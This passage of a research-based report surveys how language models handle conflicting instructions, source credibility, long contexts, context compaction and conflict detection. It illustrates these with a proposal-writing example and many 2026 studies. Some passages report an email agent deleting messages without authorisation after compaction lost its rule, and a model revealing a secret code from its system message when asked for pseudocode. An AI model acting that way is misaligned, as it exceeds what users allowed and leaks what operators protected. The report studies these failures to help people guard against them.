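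effect of the record = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source does

The table also shows the effect of when the reported events happened, measured in the same way.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the record | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 44 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 68 points |
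| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 25 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 58 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 87 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 100 points |

A small effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because these cases didn't establish which report was true. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave more weight to whether reports rested on independent evidence, which is also a sensible consideration. Qwen3.8-27B's behavior is harder to defend, because it identified the better record almost every time but made the same choices regardless.

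A user can partly correct this by stating how to weigh the evidence. In two other Qwen models of the same size, adding such a statement to an organised list of the evidence increased the effect of the record by 39 and 47 points. Attaching the metadata alone would not have been enough for these models.

### Dates, scores and source names in retrieved passages

Many systems retrieve relevant passages and attach metadata to each before the model reads it. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) tested what each kind of metadata contributes. Earlier studies had compared plain passages with fully labelled records, which changed the layout and the information at the same time. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore included a version with the labelled layout but blank metadata fields, then filled in the fields one group at a time.

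The table shows how each step changed the score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. TempLAMA asks about facts at a given date, such as which team a player belonged to in 2012. MuSiQue asks questions that require several linked facts.

| Step | TempLAMA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain passages (starting score) | 0.717 | 0.315 |
| Separate records with blank fields | −0.008 | −0.078 |
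| Add the dates between which each fact was valid | +0.220 | −0.013 |
| Add confidence scores and notes of disagreement | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| Add source details | −0.011 | +0.049 |

The layout itself hurt performance on MuSiQue, and without the blank version, that harm would have looked like an effect of the metadata. Breaking passages into records removes the connecting text that helps a model link facts. Writing the blank records in Markdown instead of JSON eliminated the loss.

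Dates account for the whole improvement on TempLAMA. On TimeQA, a different set of time-dependent questions, records with dates scored 0.045 lower than plain passages, but records with blank fields already scored 0.035 lower. Adding the dates lowered the score by only another 0.010, which could easily be noise, though Zerhoudi and colleagues count this as a case where dates hurt.

Confidence scores did not help. Inverting all of them, so that the most reliable facts had the lowest scores, had no effect on accuracy across 3,000 questions. When prompted to use the metadata, GPT-4.1-mini mentioned confidence in 70% of its answers, up from 14%, and its score on TempLAMA fell by 0.192. When asked which team Peyton Manning played for as of 2012, it chose the Colts, whose record had a confidence of 0.9, over the Broncos, whose record had lower confidence but dates that began in 2012. The confidence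 score presumably measured how well the software had extracted the fact, which has no bearing on whether the fact was still true in 2012.

Source details helped on MuSiQue and hurt slightly on TempLAMA, though the paper gives the TempLAMA loss as 0.011 in one passage and 0.040 in another. About 40% of the gain on MuSiQue came from removing a distracting identifier field at the same step. The models never cited the sources in their reasoning, so it is unclear how the source names helped. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a similar split in another system, where labels showing each passage's origin raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

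These results are compatible with the strong preferences in *Whose Facts Win?*, where two equally plausible claims differed only in their source. With ordinary retrieved passages, a model can also use the content, and a publisher's name adds little if the passages agree.

### Believing a source and obeying it

Source metadata helps a model judge what is true, whereas rank determines whose instructions it must follow. The most reliable document may not be the highest-ranked one. The proposal should use a national statistics office's figure for average wages, but if the office's web page also tells readers to reproduce its tables in full, the company has no reason to comply. The customer can require the proposal to be 15 pages, but may be wrong about how many people use its own software.

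Calboreanu's ranking uses one scale to decide both which instructions to follow and which facts to believe. It works for deciding the page count, but if the customer's requirements mention 2,000 users and the customer's system log shows 3,100, ranking the Authority first is no reason to believe 2,000. The writer should keep to the required length, use the log for the estimate and ask the customer about the discrepancy. OpenAI's Model Spec separates the two questions more cleanly, since a tool result can inform an answer without having authority to give instructions.

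Models may not clearly separate a document's control over the task from the credibility of its factual claims. An "Authority" heading is meant to give the document control, but it could also make its claims more persuasive, much as the label "verified source" did for trivia answers. None of these experiments tested that heading. A user can avoid the ambiguity by stating what the document governs, as in "Follow the customer's requirements on format and content. Check its figures against the system log."

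### When a newer document replaces an older one

Sometimes neither credibility nor rank settles a conflict. Suppose the proposal package contains two versions of the company's support policy. The version from January 2025 offers 30 days of free support after launch, and the version from June 2026 offers 60. Both are genuine, and the same director approved them, so they rank equally as Authorities. The writer needs to know which version is in force.

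Choosing the later date is a reasonable guess, but the newer document might be a draft, cover only some customers, or amend one section and leave the rest in place. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, defines the documents that still count in a set S as

front(S) = { d ∈ S : no d′ ∈ S supersedes d }

For Bacellar, one document can supersede another only if it is later, concerns the same subject, and is of a kind that can replace the other. A recall notice can supersede a drug approval, for example, but a later news story about the drug can't. Bacellar also allows orders that don't depend on time, such as ranking statutes above court rulings, and allows several orders at once.

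The newer version of a document may never reach the package. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), software that searches by meaning can't tell a 30-day policy from its 60-day amendment, because both match the question almost equally well. In one of the paper's examples, a question about an unpatched software flaw retrieved the original warning, while the notice of the patch ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents.

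An old document can also turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that one outdated medical document overturned 74 of 83 answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. In smaller models, an instruction to follow the document roughly doubled the rate of such errors. Filing an old policy under Authority and telling the model to obey it therefore risks the same kind of error.

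Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help by showing models the same old guidance with two different dates for the question, one before the guidance lapsed and one after. The models' answers changed little. This is partly reasonable, because a date shows how old a document is but not whether anyone has replaced it. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. Smaller models improved less.

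Dates do influence models in a cruder way. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), adding an invented publication date to a passage could change which of two passages a model judged more relevant, and all seven models favoured passages with newer dates when ranking a list. A model that generally prefers recent text would select the 60-day policy here, but it would also select a draft from last week.

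A statement about which version is in force has to be correct, because models may trust it over the documents themselves. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judge models to catch answers that cited replaced internet standards. The judges could read both the old and new standards, with any mention of the replacement removed. In 24 cases, an incomplete record listed the replaced standard as still in force.

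| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge but Gemma, though they also raised more false alarms about standards that were still valid.

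Someone at the company should therefore find out how the two support policies relate and write it down: "The June 2026 policy replaces the January 2025 policy for contracts signed on or after 1 July 2026." The package also needs the expected signing date, which would otherwise look like an administrative detail. If the customer plans to sign in the autumn of 2026, the proposal should offer 60 days.

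## What happens to instruction-following as the context grows

By the end of a long job, the context package is only a small part of what the model has in front of it. The model has read more files, the employee has asked for changes, and the customer's 15-page requirement lies far behind the latest message. People usually call this "long context", but a context can grow in four ways:

| What grows | Example from the proposal | What tends to grow with it |
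|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The employee attaches 200 pages of old bids | Passages that compete with the right one |
| Turns | The employee asks for a fortieth change | Tokens, and the model's own earlier replies |
| The answer | The model writes 15 pages instead of a cover letter | Places where it can break a rule |
| Dependent steps | The model estimates hours, then costs, then a price | Tokens, and often turns |

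An experiment in which two of these grow together can't show which one causes the harm. The cause matters in practice because deleting old material should help if the number of tokens is the problem, but may hurt if the model needs that material for its next step.

### More tokens

Early tests measured whether models could find a fact in a long input. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents and found that accuracy was highest when the relevant document came first or last, and noticeably lower when it was in the middle. In 2025, the company Chroma tested 18 models on inputs of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and called the decline in performance "context rot". According to Eliav's summary, no model retrieved facts reliably across its whole advertised context window.

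Tests of this kind often add length and distracting content at the same time. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the two and finds that neutral filler barely reduces retrieval performance, while passages that compete with the right answer cause most of the loss. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts with many items to process. Adding a few irrelevant sentences about green grass to every item more than doubled the context, but success rates stayed about the same. For the proposal, 200 pages of unrelated text would probably do less harm than three old bids with their own page limits.

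In July 2026, Eliav tested recall at several context lengths and in four formats. A program generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could know the answers beforehand. Eliav gave five models between about 2,000 and 128,000 tokens of it, and gave two of them up to about 512,000. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every format. The table shows some of the results at greater lengths.

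| Model and approximate length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

No format was best throughout. Plain text was the worst for Haiku and the best for Sonnet 5 at the greatest length. Token count doesn't explain Haiku's result, because the plain version was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so one hard question can move it by five points.

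Eliav also asked about false statements, such as a wrong diameter for a star. The models rarely agreed with these statements, but refused to answer more often as the context grew. Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15% at the shortest length to 79% at the longest. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku refused 70% of these questions even though it could still recall nearly every fact when asked directly, so its behaviour changed before its recall did.

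In 5,760 responses to questions whose answers weren't in the encyclopedia, no model invented an answer. This offers limited reassurance, because a model that declined every question would also have a perfect record on this test.

### Recalling a rule and obeying it

A model can remember a rule without following it, so *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measures the two separately. A model might correctly answer 15 when asked about the customer's page count and still write nine pages. Eliav's recall scores are therefore only an upper limit on how well a model could follow a rule it has to find in a long text.

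McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code one fixed rule, to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment, and changed only the text around it. One comparison lengthened the instruction file from 25 lines to 500, and another moved the rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom in five steps. Neither change had a detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance, although compliance did decline as the agent wrote more code within a session.

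McMillan's statistical analysis favoured no effect of file size over some effect, which is fairly good evidence that size made no difference. The evidence on position is weaker, because the data only failed to show a difference. However, with 50 sessions per condition, the experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of size. 500 lines is also probably less than 10,000 tokens, far below the lengths at which recall of facts began to decline in Eliav's models.

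In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an email agent to suggest messages for deletion, but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing while its context grew to 100,000 tokens. The experiment had no short context for comparison. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, which isn't among the strongest current models.

Added text alone therefore seems to make one clear rule only slightly harder to follow. A whole package is harder to follow, and task difficulty may matter more in very long contexts. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores dropped sharply when the tasks became harder. None of these experiments kept a full set of ranked instructions fixed while adding hundreds of thousands of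 tokens.

### More turns

Long conversations can weaken instruction-following at much smaller token counts. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave older open models one instruction at the start of a conversation and filled the following turns with ordinary questions and prewritten replies. In one test, all but one of these replies followed the instruction, and the exception came five turns before the end. Gemma 2 27B then followed the instruction in 74% of the 10-turn conversations but only 32% of the 50-turn ones, which averaged under 5,000 tokens. The smaller Gemma 7B's rate did not decline, but it started at only 55%.

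*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) varied the number of turns on a larger scale. Simulated users asked 50 questions in a row, with rules taken from real conversations, such as a ban on pronouns. A judge model checked every reply from ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last.

| How the rules arrived | Average loss | Loss for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
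|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The abstract gives the loss with one rule as more than 11%, which is close to the best model's result and well below the average. Part of the 63% is unsurprising, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. But even after the third rule was added, models did worse than in conversations that included all three from the start. An employee may therefore get worse results by adding requirements one message at a time than by sending them together.

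In another version, the user replaced the rule every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't prevent a model from following a rule it has just received. Accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start, possibly because the conversation now contained many replies that didn't follow the new rule, and models tend to continue such patterns.

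Some of the loss may have a simpler cause. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software kept only the most recent part, so the model could no longer see a rule from the first message.

The kind of rule also matters, but the evidence is mixed on which kind models follow for longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B kept almost every rule throughout. Robinette and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Gemma 2 27B. Its compliance with style rules, such as starting each reply with a certain word, fell from 84% to 2%, while its compliance with a group of mostly bans fell only from 65% to 58%.

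The two results are compatible if the rules that fade are mainly those that go against a model's habits. Models tend to use bullet points, but they seldom use a banned word such as "bomb" anyway. A required incident number also appears in every earlier reply, which makes the model more likely to include it again. On this account, the customer's 15 pages are more at risk than a ban on swearing, whatever their priority.

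*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) finds that pressure from the user also makes models drift from their constraints, and that the estimated effect hardly changes after controlling for the number of tokens. The paper concludes that context length doesn't explain the drift, but its evidence for this is weak because the estimate for length is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

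Newer models haven't solved the problem. *ComplexIF* (2026), published in November, combines many constraints with long conversations. Models satisfied 90.6% of requirements such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic, but only 37.5% of those that a program could check, such as format rules. Page counts and layouts belong to this second group. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns.

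### Longer answers

A long answer gives the model more chances to break the same rule. If each page independently has a 99% chance of containing no client names, a 15-page proposal has an 86% chance of containing none.

The chance that a model follows an instruction can also fall as its answer gets longer. In *LongGenBench*, a test that Kutomanov summarises, models had to write 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with requirements for particular places in the text. They noticeably departed from the requirements after about 4,000 tokens, less than half the 10,000 that a 15-page proposal might have. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met only 24% of the requirements. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asks for up to 500 sections in one answer. In the longest task, 100 sections had special constraints, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when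 asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

Most of these models are small or old. *LIFT* (2026) includes GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. When the number of constraints per section stayed the same, adding constraints elsewhere in the document affected leading models only slightly, while smaller models kept getting worse. For a leading model, the number of rules that apply to one section may therefore matter more than the length of the whole proposal. It is safer to request sections separately from a weaker model and supply only the rules that apply to each.

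### More dependent steps

Steps are dependent if each needs the result of the one before. If an error at any step ruins the final result, the chances of getting each step right multiply, as they do for independent rules. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 4 steps correctly 81% of the time and 16 steps only 44% of the time, even if its context never grew.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether steps or tokens cause the decline by giving nine models the same tasks in three forms. One task was to track several account balances through up to 32 operations. The last column of the table shows how the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) changed each time the number of operations doubled.

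| Form | What the model received | Change in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −36% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a shortened history and the current state | −50% |
| Padded | All the operations in one message | −33% |

Shortening the history made the decline steeper. The padded form started lower than the natural one but declined at about the same rate, so dividing the work into turns wasn't what made longer tasks harder. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

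Shortening the history hurts because it removes earlier work that the model still needs. Suppose the model has estimated 1,200 hours at £80 an hour, or £96,000, but the shortened history gives the total as £69,000. With the full history, the model could notice the mistake when it calculates the discount. If only the total remains, the discount, tax and final price will all be wrong.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that compression also makes it harder for an agent to tell what it has finished and what remains, even when it can look up the earlier facts again. Compression can weaken the agent's adherence to the required output format. Dropping the oldest messages worked about as well as summarising them when the agent had a moderate amount of space.

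Mittal's experiment doesn't show that tokens are harmless, because the compressed form removed tokens and information together. Greater harm from the missing information could have hidden a benefit from the shorter context. The models were also mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the tasks tested whether they could track a result, not whether they obeyed a standing rule. The paper's projections for longer jobs are also unreliable. It predicts 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, which would give only 2%.

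Evidence from current models also suggests that factors other than length matter. In *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), coding agents receive a working web application and must restore the features missing from a copy of it. The features depend on each other, so a user might have to log in before creating a board, and create the board before editing a card. As the number of missing features rose from one to eight, success fell from 100% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra and from 96% to 32% for Claude Opus 5.

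Longer contexts could have contributed to the decline in success, since the amount of code to restore grew about ninefold. Kim and colleagues therefore compared runs with similar prompt sizes, and success still declined as the number of features increased.

Compounding doesn't explain the whole decline either. Opus 5 restored single features 96% of the time, so it would have restored all eight 72% of the time if that rate had held for each feature. One likely reason it did worse is that agents didn't increase their effort in proportion to the work. With eight features to restore, they looked at the working application about 75% less often per feature than with one. A model writing a long proposal could similarly check each requirement less carefully, though this experiment didn't test that.

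### Restating the rules

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules near the end of the context. In a 2024 test called *MMMT-IF*, which Kutomanov also describes, users asked questions about images and gradually added up to six requirements over 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. Evidently, much of the difficulty was finding requirements scattered through the conversation.

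Robinette and colleagues repeated the instruction only after detecting a reply that broke it. This raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance in 50-turn conversations from 32% to 76%. Replacing the conversation with a summary, followed by the instruction, raised it to 79%. Both remedies had much smaller effects on Gemma 7B, and summarising made that model less likely to follow style rules in the longer conversations.

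These gains come mostly from older models given few rules. In the experiments on constraints, a general reminder had less predictable effects when there were many rules. Repeating the actual requirements, such as the page count and the subsection titles, is probably better than asking the model to remember its instructions.

### What summaries leave out

When an AI agent's context window is nearly full, its software often automatically has a model summarise the earlier conversation, then deletes most or all of that conversation and has the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. It keeps the token count down, but any rule missing from the summary may be permanently lost.

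After the email agent that waited for permission had its context compacted, Wang and colleagues told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions. It deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions: 28 of the 75 whose summary had lost the rule, and 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it. Restating the rule in the next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary misdescribed the task as deleting promotional email and spam, so a restated rule would also have had to overcome that description.

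In the larger test, summaries kept only 17% of users' standing rules on average. Rules about how to work survived least often. Calling a rule important or placing it later usually helped, but neither guaranteed that the summary would keep it. The test's design may explain some of the loss, because many of the conversations combined unrelated chats, and a summariser could reasonably assume that a rule from the first chat no longer applied. However, summaries of single, continuous research sessions also lost most rules.

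Stronger models also lose rules, but how many varies widely. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had coding agents recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. Although the prompt explicitly asked the models to preserve constraints, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

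Across all three models, the first summary lost an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth lost 1.9. Each new summary draws on the last, so a lost rule is unlikely to return. Some of the increase may be because the GPT models, which lost more rules, probably also wrote more of the later summaries.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of users' instructions. It lost 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This makes sense, because an agent can rediscover a feature by reading its own code, but it can't learn from the code that the user wanted to approve each change. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their assigned tasks about equally well whether compaction came early or late, so a test that scored only the finished work would miss these lost instructions.

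The most direct solution is to keep rules out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing rule into a separate list, which the software added after the summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports a similar result for company policies, where violations rose after compaction and stopped when the policy was put back.

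### The ranking after compaction

Summaries often lose instructions about how to work, and a priority ordering is one of these. A summary of the proposal job might include the customer's request for 15 pages and the employee's request for 5, but not which takes priority. Without the ranking, the model has to settle the conflict by whatever tendency it already had. None of these experiments included a ranking, so we don't know how often summaries lose one.

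Whether a document survives compaction can depend on which message contains it. In the software that Salle and colleagues used, the system message returns in full after every compaction, while rules in the user's first message survive only if the summary repeats them. In *RECAP* (2026), the software also keeps the original task prompt and adds the summary after it. A customer's requirements would survive under both arrangements if they were in a system message, but could disappear under either if they were pasted into a later message. The separate list that Wang and colleagues tested collects rules only from what the user writes, so it could miss a page limit in a document that the agent opened itself.

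For the proposal, the employee can keep a short file of the current requirements and paste it in before each new section and after each compaction: "15 pages, 8 subsections, no client names. On these points, the customer's requirements override my messages." The file should contain only the instructions that take priority, so if the customer changes the limit to 12 pages, the employee should replace the old figure.

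## Finding and removing conflicts before the model answers

A person or a program can apply the ranking before the instructions reach the model and remove any that conflict with a higher-ranked one, so the model has no conflict to resolve. This is attractive because the best model Zhang and colleagues tested passed fewer than half of the tasks when it had to apply the ranks itself.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, treat a conflict as a defect in the prompt, like a bug in a program. Their survey sorts defects into six groups: intent, content, formatting, context, efficiency and maintenance. Conflicting instructions, such as a request for a summary with extensive detail, come under intent. A model may follow either instruction or muddle the two. They recommend clarifying the priority or removing one instruction, but don't test which works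 better. Removing the wrong one can leave the prompt underspecified, which is another defect on their list.

### The procedure applied to the proposal

Calboreanu's workflow already has a place for this work. In Calboreanu's Reviewer stage, someone lists every requirement, constraint, gap and conflict before the Design stage begins. Suppose the proposal package contains these instructions:

> Customer's requirements: 15 pages, with 8 subsections. State prices without tax.
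>
> Company rules: Do not name clients.
>
> Company checklist: At most 10 pages.
>
> Typed prompt: Write the proposal. Make it concise and keep it to 5 pages. Mention the permit system we built for Harwell County Council.

The reviewer can resolve the conflicts in five steps:

1. **List the instructions and their ranks.** Apart from the request to write the proposal, there are eight. Three come from the customer (rank 1), one from the company rules (rank 3), one from the checklist (rank 4) and three from the prompt (rank 5).
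2. **Group the ones that clash.** The three page counts form one group. The ban on client names and the mention of Harwell form another.
3. **Choose the winners.** The customer's 15 pages and the ban on client names rank highest in their groups.
4. **Delete or rewrite the losers.** The other two page counts can go. The request to mention Harwell conflicts with the ban only because it includes a name, so the reviewer can keep the project and remove the name.
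5. **Check the output against the remaining instructions.** The checklist needs the same correction, or an auditor will reject the draft for having more than 10 pages.

The model receives this:

> Write a proposal of 15 pages with 8 subsections, in a concise style. State prices without tax. Mention the permit system we built for a county council, and do not name any client.

The new prompt has six instructions instead of eight, and no ranking. The rejected page counts must also be removed from any files the model will see, or the conflict will remain in the package.

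Developers already automate parts of finding and removing conflicts. *IF-GEO* (2026), a method for revising web content for AI search engines, prompts a model to detect incompatible suggestions and keep the more necessary one. The model also combines compatible suggestions, such as "Shorten text" and "Add link", into one instruction. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) includes a similar prompt and a second one that removes instructions the current question can't trigger. The second could be useful for a long file of standing preferences.

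The second step needs a strict definition of a conflict, or the reviewer will delete instructions that are merely hard to follow together. *SEIF* (2026) gives a judge model a prompt saying that constraints don't conflict if at least one output could satisfy them all, however tight the word limit. By this test, "concise" and "15 pages" both stay. The prompt also requires at least one pair of constraints to be mutually exclusive, which would miss a conflict among three instructions when any two of them are compatible.

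### Whether models notice conflicts

A reviewer with hundreds of instructions will probably want a model to find the conflicts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on this task in *ConInstruct*. They started with 100 requests with compatible constraints, then added contradictory constraints to make 864 prompts with one conflict each. In one example, an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

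The models had to label each prompt as containing a conflict or not. The F1 score combines the share of conflicts a model detects with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%. Labeling every prompt as containing a conflict would score about 66%, roughly what Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored.

The two best models' scores on the nine types of conflict imply that Claude caught about 99% of conflicts but also flagged 26 of the 100 prompts that had none, while DeepSeek-R1 caught about 92% and flagged only 8. Claude's results are better if a person will check each flagged prompt. DeepSeek-R1's are safer if a program will delete instructions automatically, because a missed conflict leaves the prompt as it was, while a false alarm can remove a valid instruction.

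Conflicts between different kinds of constraint were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both constraints were of the same kind, such as two lengths, but 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a style rule. The clash between Harwell's name and the company's ban is closer to the second case.

Models that could detect a conflict often didn't mention it while doing the task. GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it chose an instruction and explained the choice. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged conflicts in 32% of cases when there were one or two and 64% when there were five or six, so a user who has made a single mistake is less likely to hear about it than one who has made several.

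When these models didn't point out a conflict, they tended to follow the later constraint. Laddha and colleagues found the opposite for instructions in a single message, so a user can't rely on position to settle an unnoticed conflict.

He and colleagues also told four models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found. The table shows how often the models asked for clarification.

| Model | One conflict, normal prompt | One conflict, told to check | No conflict, told to check |
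|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

If one request in ten contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask questions about 46 of every 100 requests, 36 of them unnecessarily. Companies have since replaced all four models, and newer models raise fewer false alarms in the monitoring experiments described below.

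### Checking a long prompt in advance

Labelling the parts of a prompt reduces the number of comparisons needed to find conflicts. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code into 56 blocks and labelled each one by the topics it covered and by whether it was a requirement, a prohibition, advice or information. Checking every pair of blocks against five rules would have taken about 15,680 comparisons. Skipping pairs that a rule couldn't apply to, such as those with no topic in common, left between 100 and 200.

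The search found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. The model was supposed to use a to-do list tool at all times, but the instructions for committing code and opening pull requests banned it. The ban looks like an exception to the general rule, so deleting either instruction would be a mistake. It is better to write the exception into the general rule, as Mason also recommends. In 13 other cases, a rule was repeated in different words, and the copies could become contradictory if someone edited one and forgot the rest.

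Mason estimates that ordinary software could detect 20 of the 21 problems without a language model. That depends on accurate labels, which a person wrote in this case. Mason also asked ten models in turn to read the prompt and note anything interesting, which produced 116 findings. Running the models on this prompt and two other companies' prompts cost $0.27 in total, not counting one model used through a subscription. However, according to a correction from October 2026, nobody recorded a verdict on each finding, so the number of real problems is unknown. *Imperative Interference* (2026) points out that the analysis also doesn't measure how the contradictions affect the model's behaviour.

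### Labelling a conflicting text or removing it

After finding a conflict, the reviewer could leave the losing text in the package and label it as lower-ranking. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a small pilot that compared labelling with removal. The pilot used 32 artificial cases in which an original record answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone had authorised a registration. It then added one or five copies of an assistant's summary that contradicted the record.

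The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, always had an instruction to prioritize original statements and records. It received the material as plain text, with source and type labels, or with the assistant's summaries filtered out. It answered each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, for a total of 64 answers. The table shows the number of correct answers and, in brackets, the number of cases the model got right in both orders.

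| Presentation | No summary | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 37 (5) | 36 (4) | 28 (4) |
| Labelled | 45 (13) | 34 (8) | 32 (4) |
| Filtered | 45 (13) | 45 (13) | 45 (13) |

Labels helped when nothing contradicted the record, but five labelled summaries reduced the score to 32 out of 64, the same as guessing. The filtered score couldn't change, because the filter removed every summary and the model received the same prompt each time. The experiment therefore shows that keeping a text out of the prompt helps, but it doesn't show that the model learned to disregard the text.

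Filtering still left 19 wrong answers. All were in cases where the model changed its answer when the order of the options changed, so it was probably responding to that order as well as to the records. The model has half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models may make much better use of labels. The cases also follow a few templates, and the labels were always correct.

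The filter's task was easy because every assistant summary was wrong. In the proposal, a filter that removes everything from a low-ranked source would do more damage, because it would delete the employee's request for concise writing along with the request for 5 pages. The reviewer has to assess individual instructions, which takes more judgement than checking a label.

### Warnings while the model works

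Some conflicts appear only after work starts, when the employee adds a request or an agent opens a new file. Kariyappa and Suh read models' reasoning to study how the models fail in such cases. A model can miss a relevant instruction (an identification failure), notice both instructions but choose the wrong one (a resolution failure), or choose the right one but write something that violates it (a realization failure).

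In one experiment, up to eight ordinary exchanges separated a system message from a conflicting user request. A judge model examined each wrong answer to find the earliest failure. On rules about form, such as word counts or required words, more exchanges generally meant more failures. When the two instructions were next to each other, Qwen3.6-35B's failures mostly came from choosing the wrong one, but as the distance grew, it increasingly missed the system's instruction. These categories are approximate because written reasoning may not fully reflect what happens inside a model.

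In one realization failure, the system message contained a secret code and a ban on revealing it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model's reasoning mentioned the ban, but its pseudocode included the secret code. Such cases are a good reason to check the output even when the model seems to have understood the ranking.

A model that fails to obey a rule may still detect that a request conflicts with it when that is its only task. In a test by Kariyappa and Suh, the system message told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. As the number of exchanges in between rose from one to eight, the share of answers that stayed in English fell from 61.7% to zero. When asked separately whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, the same model was right almost every time. This suggests that a separate request to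 the same model can be enough to detect a conflict, although Mason argues that the agent resolving a conflict can't also be the one detecting it.

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build an input monitor:

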